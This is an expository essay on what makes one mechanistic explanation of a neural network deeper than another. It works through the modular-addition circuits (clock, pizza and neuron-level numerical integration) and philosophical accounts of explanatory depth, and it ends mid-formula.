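# What makes one mechanistic explanation of a neural network deeper than another

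## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what depth adds

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A mechanistic explanation describes how a network's internal parts causally produce its behaviour. Two explanations of the same network can both be true but differ in depth, which is how far an explanation goes beyond being true of the network. Researchers have no settled way of measuring depth.

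Such explanations are needed because nobody writes down the procedure that a trained neural network follows. Developers choose an architecture and a training process, and training then adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can still compute every intermediate value exactly, repeat any run and alter any part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this situation with the three levels at which David Marr analysed information-processing machines. The implementation level, which for a network is matrix multiplication, is fully known. People don't understand the algorithmic level (which steps the network carries out, on which representations) or the computational level (what the steps achieve and why they suit the task).

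### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every position in the text, and each layer adds something to that vector. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

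An attention head moves information from some positions to others. If xᵢ is the vector at position i, and Q, K, V and O are the head's four weight matrices, the head computes a score (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) for each position j that position i can attend to, then rescales the scores into proportions aᵢⱼ that sum to one. It then adds to position i the sum of the vectors O V xⱼ, weighted by aᵢⱼ. So Q and K determine where the head attends, and V and O determine what it copies from there. Interpretability researchers call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Someone can know that a head attends to the previous word, for example, without knowing what it copies from that word.

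An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices could be combined into one that described the layer completely. The function prevents this because it makes different neurons switch on for different inputs.

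Some neurons come close to representing one recognisable thing, like the units in vision models that respond to curves, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The same is true of attention heads, according to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, usually as directions in its activations. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The method relies on the assumptions that features are sparse, so that few are active at once, and that they lie along directions. The dictionary is also not unique. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs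 a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that individual features can vary between independently trained SAEs even where the larger subspaces that contain them recur.

A circuit, in the broad sense, is a subset of a network's components and their connections that is said to carry out a given behaviour. One much-studied circuit consists of attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small that together identify the indirect object of a clause.

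Reading a property out of the activations shows only that the information is there, and later layers may not use it. A stronger test of whether a part belongs to a circuit is ablation, which means removing the part, for example by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. But when experimenters remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies across inputs. They compare it with experiments on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes a temporary deficit. An ablation can show that a part matters and still leave several possible accounts of what it does. To choose between them, a researcher has to state the operation that the part supposedly performs and predict which later quantities will and will not change under a given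 intervention.

### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. All four conditions have to hold.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, which is the function that maps input tokens to probabilities for the next token. It does not cover the software around the network, such as the sampling method, prompts or tools. An explanation of a chatbot's answer that relies on the reasoning it printed beforehand is about the whole system, so it is not model-level.

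An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the condition with an explanation that fails it, in which a pen falls off a desk "because the aether pushed the bottle" and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation is causal, but the aether does not exist. The condition is harder to apply to networks because features are not visible the way bottles are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with a version of the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation predicts the activations at successive layers, and interventions on the supposed features have the predicted effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing in the network corresponded to those features. This argument seems right for explanations that pass demanding tests, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers run in practice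 may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

Causal-mechanistic explanations go step by step from cause to outcome without unexplained gaps. The law "all metals expand when heated" applies to a hot rod but doesn't give the mechanism, which is that the rod's atoms vibrate harder and move apart. Citing a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) or a correlation doesn't give a mechanism either. Applied strictly, this condition would exclude most published work, which explains only pieces of networks. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi give partial credit to methods whose results can form part of an end-to-end explanation.

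That paper also defines a falsifiable explanation as one that yields predictions a test could contradict. For example, if a certain head carries the subject of the sentence forward, removing that head should cause specific errors, but hardly any predictions follow from the claim that the model "uses context".

A valid explanation can still be wrong about the network it describes, so faithfulness matters too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the intermediate values in the explanation closely match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs. For example, two programs might both add numbers correctly, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up sums in a stored table. A description of either program is behaviourally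 faithful to both, but explanatorily faithful only to the program it describes.

It can be hard to tell whether two explanations differ in truth or in depth. For example, two research groups studied how networks learn the same algorithmic task and published explanations that appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. At most one of those mechanisms can be the one the network uses, and more evidence should decide between them. The question of which explanation is deeper arises when both are consistent with the evidence.

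### The full trace

Every network automatically has one valid explanation, the full trace of its computation. For a network f that gives output y on input x, the trace lists every multiplication and addition in order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. It is as faithful as an explanation can be, and it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y.

A toy network shows what is wrong with a step-by-step trace as an explanation. The network takes two numbers, a and b, and has two neurons. One computes a − b and the other b − a, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is the sum of the two. On the input (7, 4), the first neuron gives 3, the second gets −3 and replaces it with 0, and the output is 3 + 0 = 3. Every step in this trace is true of the network and causes what follows, and anyone can test the trace by changing a number and running the network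 again. But a reader who has only the trace learns nothing about the input (2, 9) without redoing the arithmetic. Another explanation is that the network outputs the distance between the two numbers, with one neuron covering the case where a is larger and the other the case where b is larger. This explanation is also true and also about parts and causes, but it covers every pair of numbers. It also makes the result of an ablation obvious, since without the second neuron the network must output zero whenever b is larger.

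With two neurons the difference is a matter of convenience. With a full-size language model, the trace is far too long for anyone to read, and like the toy trace it would explain only one input. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the trace is a valid explanation but not a good one. They grade it against a list of explanatory virtues, which are qualities that give a reason to prefer one explanation over another. The trace does perfectly on accuracy, precision and falsifiability. It fails on simplicity because it compresses nothing in the original weights, on unification because it treats every input separately, and on fruitfulness because it yields no new predictions.

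Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals, such as better control. Read literally, this definition would credit a person who calculates the network's outputs by hand with understanding it, since with the weights and unlimited patience they could predict the output for any input without error. That could be an objection to the verdict on fruitfulness. But I doubt the definition is meant to cover this case, because the person gets the prediction by running the network, and the explanation adds nothing.

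Correct prediction is therefore not enough for depth. It also matters how much work the explanation saves.

A true explanation can teach almost nothing if it keeps every detail or if it keeps none. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that describing a component only as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. The description is very short and fits every part of every network. They rule it out by requiring enough detail to reconstruct what each explained component does.

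### What could count as going further

The field has no agreed definition of depth and rarely uses the word. Authors more often write about understanding, simplicity or completeness, and they do not always mean the same thing by these terms. In circuit research, a circuit is complete if it and the whole model still behave alike after experimenters remove the same parts from both. For Gauderis and colleagues, an interpretation is complete if every component has been explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right measure of simplicity an open question. Causal abstraction, a formal theory for matching a simple causal model to a network, gives little help with degrees of depth. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the theory's strict notion of equivalence makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to reason about. *There Will Be a Scientific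 Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely a qualitative science that relies on human judgement.

There may be no single ranking of explanations by depth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it, since a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than a crude intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. People can still ask which of two explanations is deeper once they fix the behaviour to be explained, the precision required and the purpose.

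The depth of an explanation can be judged by four criteria. The first is the range of questions it lets people answer, including questions about what would happen if something were different. The second is description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation together with whatever it leaves unexplained. The third is how much the explanation shortens a proof of a bound on the network's performance, compared with running the network on every input. The fourth is causal completeness, which means leaving out no contributing step and filling none with an unexplained component. These criteria can conflict. For example, the full trace has no causal gaps but is enormously long.

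Researchers disagree about whether an explanation can stop at some of the points where they tend to stop. One dispute is whether it may end in a lookup table, a list of inputs with their outputs and no rule connecting them. Another is whether naming an attention head's role explains the head or only labels what still needs explaining. The third is whether someone understands a network if they know its features but not the algorithm that turns them into further features and outputs. Better tools have not closed this last gap, between seeing a feature and understanding the computation, and Hu and colleagues think the tools' success has made it larger and more subtle.

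## One small network explained at three levels of detail

A network that adds two numbers modulo p is a standard small example in mechanistic interpretability, and researchers have explained it in enough detail to show how one true explanation can be deeper than another. Addition modulo p wraps around to zero at p, as the hours on a clock do at twelve. With p = 59, for example, 17 + 50 gives 67 − 59 = 8. The network takes a and b as tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer c from 0 to p − 1. Its answer is the c with the highest logit.

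Three papers from 2023 and 2024 describe such networks in increasing detail. They cover the features, the algorithm that uses them, and how single neurons carry out the algorithm's hardest step. The networks are toy models, mostly with a single transformer layer. Each group trained its own networks, so together the papers describe one kind of network, not one set of weights.

### The features: numbers as points on circles

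Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors that the network assigns to the numbers 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

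At frequency 14, the network represents a number a by the two values cos(ka) and sin(ka), where k = 2π·14/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves the point 14/113 of a turn. Each frequency puts the same numbers on a circle in a different order.

The same waves appear at the output. Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits with a weighted sum of cos(k(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies, and this sum explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Each wave peaks at c = a+b. At other values of c the waves mostly cancel, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

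Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Someone who knew only that the network adds modulo 113 could not have predicted either result.

The features also help to predict what happens during training. These networks show grokking, in which they memorise the training pairs early and their accuracy on unseen pairs jumps much later. In the main run, the loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly after about 9,400 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier checkpoints using only the five frequencies. That loss had started to fall well before the jump, so the general solution was already growing while the network's behaviour on unseen pairs looked unchanged. But *Understanding AI from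 the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### The algorithm: clock and pizza

The features leave open how the network gets from separate waves for a and b to a wave for a+b. Nanda and colleagues proposed that it multiplies, using the identity

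cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka)·cos(kb) − sin(ka)·sin(kb)

and a similar one for the sine. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the clock algorithm, because it amounts to adding two angles. Attention can supply the multiplication, since the proportions in which a head mixes positions themselves depend on the input.

Zhong and colleagues trained some networks with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, where the heads always mix the positions in the same proportions. A constant-attention network can't multiply its inputs before the MLP layer. It still learned circles and still added correctly, by a method that Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm. For each frequency it has four steps:

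1. Represent a as (cos(ka), sin(ka)) and b as (cos(kb), sin(kb)).
2. Average the two points. The midpoint has the coordinates m·cos(k(a+b)/2) and m·sin(k(a+b)/2), where m = cos(k(a−b)/2).
3. Double the angle in the MLP layer, which gives |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · (cos(k(a+b)), sin(k(a+b))).
4. Score each answer c by taking the dot product with (cos(kc), sin(kc)). The logit is |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c)).

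The midpoint in step 2 is at half the angle the network needs, and the factor m can be negative, which moves the point to the opposite side of the circle. Doubling the angle fixes both problems, since two directions half a turn apart become the same direction when their angles are doubled.

With p = 59 and frequency 12, k = 2π·12/59, and each step from one number to the next is about 73 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 17 is at 165 degrees and 50 is at 61 degrees. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 226 degrees, which is the angle of 8. In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint between the two points is at 113 degrees and about 0.62 from the centre, because |cos(k(17−50)/2)| ≈ 0.62. Doubling 113 gives 226, so the logits are 0.62·cos(k(8−c)) and peak at c = 8.

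One frequency gives the right answer only by a small margin. On this circle, 8 scores 0.618 and its neighbours, 3 and 13, each score 0.614. At frequency 18, however, 8 scores 0.98 while 3 and 13 both score −0.96, so adding the scores from the two frequencies puts 8 ahead of them by a wide margin.

The pizza algorithm produces only a weak signal when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on a circle. At frequency 12, for example, 30 lies at 37 degrees and 3 at 220, so their midpoint is almost at the centre and the amplitude |cos(k(30−3)/2)| falls to about 0.03. The logits still peak at the correct answer, 33, but so weakly that this frequency contributes almost nothing. The network then depends on its other circles. At frequencies 18, 21 and 22, the amplitudes for this pair are 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98.

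Knowing the algorithm makes it possible to predict which inputs will be hard, which knowing the features alone does not. Two networks can have the same circles, but a network's logits should depend on a−b if it uses the pizza algorithm and not if it uses the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the embeddings down to a single circle. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, this network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a−b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not vary with a−b.

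Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy in their main experiments had circular embeddings. The researchers left the others largely unexplained.

Step 3 was also still incomplete. Saying that the MLP layer doubles the angle describes the result but doesn't explain how a row of neurons could produce it with ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Zhong and colleagues offered a simple illustration, the approximation cos(2t) ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|, but noted that trained networks use something more complicated. For one related network, they printed the weights of the 44 neurons that serve one circle and plotted the combined output, which closely followed a wave at double the angle. The plot shows that these neurons double the angle, but a reader could not tell from the weights why this works.

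The algorithm doesn't determine how an MLP layer computes cos(k(a+b)), either. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a hand-built ReLU layer that does it in a different way. The layer approximates squares with groups of eight neurons, then combines the squares to get the products that the clock algorithm needs.

### The neurons: rectangles under a curve

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to explain step 3 from the weights. They argued that both earlier papers had treated the MLP layer as a black box and established what it computes only by running it on every possible input. They used constant-attention networks with p = 59 and 512 MLP neurons. Their main network had key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

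Almost every neuron in this network works mainly at one frequency, and it has a phase φ, which is the angle by which its wave is shifted. Leaving out a scale factor, the neuron's input is the average of cos(ka+φ) and cos(kb+φ), which equals

cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ).

The neuron applies ReLU to its pre-activation and adds the result to the logit of every answer c, with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase.

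The factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is the same for all neurons of one frequency, so its absolute value can come out in front. What remains is a sum over neurons of ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ), each multiplied by a positive number that depends on the neuron's weights. Yip and colleagues read each term as the area of a rectangle. The product of the two functions is the height and the positive number is the width. If the phases cover the whole circle, the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve:

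∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the wave that step 4 needs. The MLP layer therefore carries out steps 3 and 4 by numerical integration, together with the weights that lead from it to the logits.

The integral follows from the shape of ReLU. The function ReLU(cos θ) follows the cosine where it is positive and is flat where it is negative, and it can be written as a sum of waves:

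ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2)·cos θ + (2/(3π))·cos 2θ − (2/(15π))·cos 4θ + …

The wave that matters is cos 2θ, the second harmonic, which ReLU creates by flattening half of the original wave. Now let θ = k(a+b)/2 + φ. Then kc + 2φ equals 2θ − k(a+b−c), so the second factor in the integral is

cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)) = cos 2θ · cos(k(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ · sin(k(a+b−c)).

Over a full turn, the product of two waves of different frequency averages to zero, and so does the product of a sine and a cosine, so only the product of cos 2θ with itself contributes. The integral of cos² 2θ over a full turn is π, so the result is (2/(3π)) · π · cos(k(a+b−c)) = (2/3)·cos(k(a+b−c)). When cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the sign inside the ReLU flips, which is equivalent to shifting every θ by half a turn. That shift leaves cos 2θ unchanged, so the same formula holds.

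The derivation explains why the output phase must be double the input phase. If the two phases were equal, the weights would pick out the first harmonic, cos θ, and the result would be a wave at half the required angle. The derivation also covers Zhong and colleagues' illustration as a special case. With eight neurons at evenly spaced phases, the sum gives the full version of their |cos t| − |sin t| construction.

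The integral also predicts the effects of deleting neurons in the MLP layer. For any one pair of inputs, only the neurons whose phases lie in a particular half of the circle receive positive input, and the rest output zero. Deleting the neurons in one range of phases should therefore distort that frequency's contribution much more for some sums than for others. The pizza algorithm alone doesn't predict this pattern, because it describes the doubling as a single step.

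### How well the evidence supports the integral

For the neurons at frequency 12 in the main network, the output phase is very close to twice the input phase (R² above 0.99). But the phases are spaced around the circle about as irregularly as random points, with gaps between neighbouring phases that average 0.054 radians and have a standard deviation of 0.049.

When Yip and colleagues ran the sum on all inputs, it differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived a bound on this error without running all the inputs. The curve that the rectangles approximate never has a slope steeper than 2, so at any point a rectangle's height differs from the curve by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The calculation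 takes time linear in the number of parameters.

The resulting bounds on the relative error are 0.70, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48 for frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Assuming that the integral is zero would give a relative error of 1, so these bounds are informative. Yip and colleagues treat how little computation this check takes as a measure of how well they understand the layer. But the bounds are more than ten times the actual error, which they attribute to not fully understanding how the network does its integration. For example, errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they had no efficient way to account for this.

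The bounds also don't guarantee that the network adds correctly. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2, and the bounds cover only the |x|/2 part, at each neuron's main frequency. They leave out several smaller terms, including the MLP layer's biases. An appendix lists what a complete proof would still have to include.

Yip and colleagues then trained another 150 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons broke this pattern. Of the 100 networks with no exceptions, 78 showed phase doubling with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency, but only 54 passed the test for evenly spread phases. The sum differed from the integral by less than 10% in 82% of the combinations of network and frequency. Integration therefore seems to be the usual method in networks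 of this kind, though Yip and colleagues' statement that the results generalise is a little stronger than these numbers support.

### What happens when the amplitude is near zero

Yip and colleagues found that the formula for the clock algorithm described the main network's logits better than the formula for the pizza algorithm (R² of 0.98 versus 0.86), even though the network has constant attention and was supposed to use the pizza algorithm. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from |x|/2, the pizza formula fit better (0.99 versus 0.85), so something else in the network was making its full output look more like a clock's.

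They traced the difference to secondary frequencies. Besides its main frequency, a neuron usually responds weakly to a second frequency that is twice as high. Neurons with main frequency 12 have 24 as their secondary frequency, for example. The phase of this second wave is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. Putting it through the same kind of integral gives a contribution proportional to

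−cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c)).

For the difficult pair, 30 and 3, cos(k(a−b)) at frequency 12 is almost exactly −1, so the contribution is positive, about as large as it can be, and peaks at the correct answer, 33. When a and b are equal, the contribution is negative, but the main amplitude is at its maximum, so the loss does little harm. The secondary frequencies even out the logits across different values of a−b, so the clock formula fits them very well.

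Zhong and colleagues had already found extra circles in the embeddings, which they called accompanying pizzas, that contribute a term of the same form. Removing these circles hardly affected their trained network, which was still 99.7% accurate. The neuron-level analysis shows how the compensation works even when it comes through the same neurons as the main frequency, and explains a result that would otherwise be evidence against the pizza algorithm.

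### Later corrections and extensions

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the main correction, to the difference between clock and pizza, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at the inputs to the MLP layer's neurons before ReLU. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation within a group lay in two dimensions. The points filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do, whereas a clock would have put them on a circle. They also proved that the clock's circle can't arise if each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b and the phases satisfy a symmetry condition. They found that trained networks almost always meet this symmetry condition, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur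 naturally.

If this is right, Nanda and colleagues identified the correct features, but the algorithm attributed to networks with ordinary attention needs revising. The explanation of the pizza algorithm still holds and may apply more widely than Yip and colleagues claimed. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs are harder to interpret, because two networks can feed the same representation into their MLP layers and still process it differently.

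*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also plays down the distinction. It describes both kinds of network as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. With p = 59, a neuron at frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it, because 59/15 is close to 4. Each group of neurons thus gives an approximate remainder, and together the groups pick out one answer. This description covers more networks than the pizza algorithm but gives less detail about each.

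Results from a different architecture support the integral. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks without attention, using p = 23 and 512 neurons. They again found one frequency per neuron, output phases at double the input phases, and phases spread nearly evenly within each frequency. They describe the neurons as taking a majority vote in which individual errors cancel, and in terms of the integral, those errors are the unwanted harmonics of ReLU.

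The phases may not need to be exactly evenly spaced. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random input phases gives the correct sum with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. In that construction, each neuron has separate input phases for a and b, and its output phase is their sum. When the two input phases are equal, the output phase is twice the input phase, as in Yip and colleagues' work. The pattern can fail with very few neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained alone on the task need not settle on one frequency.

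Some evidence suggests that full-size language models use related mechanisms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. They found that the model uses the same base-10 addition circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This finding is about the circuit and its algorithm, and does not show that the model's MLP layers add by numerical integration.

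## Depth as the range of questions an explanation answers

Most accounts of explanatory depth in the philosophy of science connect depth with generality, but they disagree about which kind of generality matters. An explanation may hold under more possible changes to one system, or it may apply to more systems.

To compare the accounts, suppose a language model that writes code has a neuron whose activation, in texts of about 100 tokens, equals the number of unclosed brackets. The neuron adds three times its activation to the logit of the closing bracket. One such text has four opening brackets and three closing ones, so the activation is 1 and the neuron adds 3 to the logit. Without the neuron, the closing bracket's logit would be 2 below the highest, so the neuron is the reason the model writes a closing bracket.

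Two descriptions of this neuron are true. The fine-grained one lists its 768 inputs and the 768 weights that multiply them, and shows that the products add up to 1. The coarse one is that the neuron counts unclosed brackets.

### What would happen if things were different

In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) hold that an explanation gives the actual values of some variables and a generalisation, Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), that shows how the outcome Y depends on them. The generalisation must be invariant, meaning it continues to hold under at least some interventions that change the outcome. An intervention is an idealised manipulation that affects Y only by changing the Xs.

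Their example is a formula that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it gets. The formula explains the height because it shows how much taller the plant would be with more water. But the explanation is shallow, since the formula fails in many conditions where a theory of plant physiology would still hold. One generalisation is deeper than another if it is invariant under a wider range of interventions, and so lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different.

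Hitchcock and Woodward list several ways of widening the range. For example, a generalisation may hold for more values of a variable, or depend less on how someone changes that variable. Perhaps the most fundamental way is to include a variable that another generalisation treats as a background condition. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration, but only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they also cover a fall on Mars and show what Galileo's law depends on.

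The coarse counting rule for the bracket neuron can be deepened in the same way. Suppose the attention head that supplies the counts averages over the whole text. The neuron's activation is then 100·(opened − closed)/n, where n is the number of tokens so far. After 200 tokens, one unclosed bracket gives an activation of only 0.5, which raises the closing bracket's logit by 1.5, and the model writes something else. Someone using the counting rule would wrongly predict a closing bracket.

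The rule also has to hold for values near the actual ones. Hitchcock and Woodward exclude formulas that match the facts only at scattered points, which they compare to a stopped clock. This condition is useful in interpretability, where a researcher might fit an account of a neuron to a few test prompts.

On this account, adding relevant variables makes an explanation deeper. Leaving out detail doesn't in itself make it deeper, though leaving out irrelevant variables does no harm. The fine-grained description of the neuron, together with the weights of the earlier layers, lets someone answer every question about brackets that the coarse description does, as well as others, such as what would happen if an experimenter doubled the 300th number in the vector. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that early versions of the theory,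 including this one, do not seem to make high-level explanations superior in any case.

In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) draws a similar conclusion about physics. Fundamental laws hold under every physically possible change, so on Hitchcock and Woodward's account they always give the deepest explanations. Woodward had argued elsewhere that a record of every molecule in a gas omits the conditions under which the pressure would have been different, which the ideal gas law provides. Weslake replies that the molecular explanation already contains this information, because physicists get it by applying that explanation to many starting states.

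If Weslake is right about Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth, the deepest explanation of any neural network on that account is its complete set of weights. Hitchcock and Woodward ask only whether an explanation provides the resources for answering a question, and the weights do, however long the calculation takes. The range of questions therefore can't be the only measure of depth. An account of depth also needs either a reason to value abstraction or some measure of how much calculation the answers take.

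### Leaving out what makes no difference

Strevens (2011), summarizing his 2008 book *Depth*, notes that people call an explanation deep either because it goes far down towards the physical details or because it is strikingly general. His reason for valuing abstraction is that a good explanation includes only the causal factors that make a difference to whether the phenomenon occurs, and omits those that affect only how it occurs. It is the least detailed causal story that still implies the outcome or makes it highly probable.

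A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Its exact path is part of the causal history, but every path ends in the same place, so an explanation of where the marble ends up should leave the path out. Strevens explains idealisation in a similar way. The standard explanation of Boyle's law falsely assumes that gas molecules never collide, but the collisions make no difference to whether the gas follows the law. The false assumption helps to communicate that the collisions don't matter.

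This test removes nearly everything in the fine-grained description of the bracket neuron. The exact weights are unnecessary, because many other sets of weights would also have led the model to write the closing bracket. The exact activation is unnecessary too, because the model writes the bracket whenever the bracket gains more than 2. The gain is 300 times the number of unclosed brackets divided by n, so this condition holds when the text has more than one unclosed bracket for every 150 tokens. It explains both the model's choice in the 100-token text and its different choice at 200 tokens.

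How much detail an explanation can leave out depends on the question it answers. An explanation of why the logit rose by exactly 3 has to include the exact ratio of unclosed brackets to tokens.

Weslake also values abstraction, which he defines as the range of possible situations that a whole explanation applies to. The ideal gas law is more abstract than a record of every molecule because it applies to everything the record does and to many other situations. Likewise, the coarse description of the neuron would apply to a second network that had learned the same behaviour with different weights. Weslake treats abstraction and invariance as separate dimensions of depth, so each description of the neuron is deeper than the other in one respect.

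Neither philosopher offers a way to calculate depth. Weslake thinks a general measure of abstraction is unlikely, although he can rank two explanations when one covers every case the other does. Strevens trades off generality, accuracy and cohesion. Cohesion excludes explanations that patch together unrelated causal routes. His book's reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews object that he does not say how to measure these qualities or weigh them against each other. An interpretability researcher would have the same difficulty deciding how many of a neuron's small effects to ignore.

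### More phenomena from fewer patterns

A third group of accounts connects depth with unification. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, separates understanding from prediction and from familiarity. A barometer lets people predict a storm without understanding why it comes, and people who use a refrigerator every day may have no idea how it works. He also argues that a fact can explain others without being explained itself, since physicists explain many things by the behaviour of particles that they accept as a brute fact. He proposes that science increases understanding by reducing the number of laws that people have to accept independently. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in terms of patterns of argument. For him, an explanation belongs to a system that derives many facts by reusing a few patterns.

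Suppose the code-writing model has two more neurons, one that responds to unclosed square brackets and one that responds to unclosed curly brackets. The coarse description covers all three neurons with a single pattern that has a blank for the type of bracket, while the fine description lists different weights for each. Leaving out the weights shows the pattern the neurons share, so the coarse description is deeper on this account.

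Hitchcock and Woodward reject this kind of generality. They imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans and the other in only one species of snail. If the rules for both circuits hold under the same interventions, Hitchcock and Woodward see no reason to call the explanation of the common circuit deeper.

They also think that Kitcher can't allow for degrees of depth. He says that birth control pills do not explain a man's failure to become pregnant because an explanation based on the man's sex belongs to a more unified system. But if being less unified disqualifies an explanation, then a shallow explanation is not an explanation at all.

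The example of the two circuits is convincing if the goal is to explain only one circuit, because knowing about the square-bracket neuron does not help predict what the round-bracket neuron will do. But a researcher who wants to explain the whole network has thousands of components to account for, so a pattern that covers three of them is useful.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine ideas from several of these traditions into a framework for mechanistic interpretability. They treat explanatory virtues as signs that an explanation is true, whereas Hitchcock and Woodward use depth to compare explanations that are all acceptable. The same virtues can serve both purposes, so we can't tell from a high score alone whether an explanation is deeper or more likely to be true.

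Two of the virtues concern how an explanation connects different observations. Co-explanation applies to the data x₁, …, xₙ that researchers already have:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E)) ]

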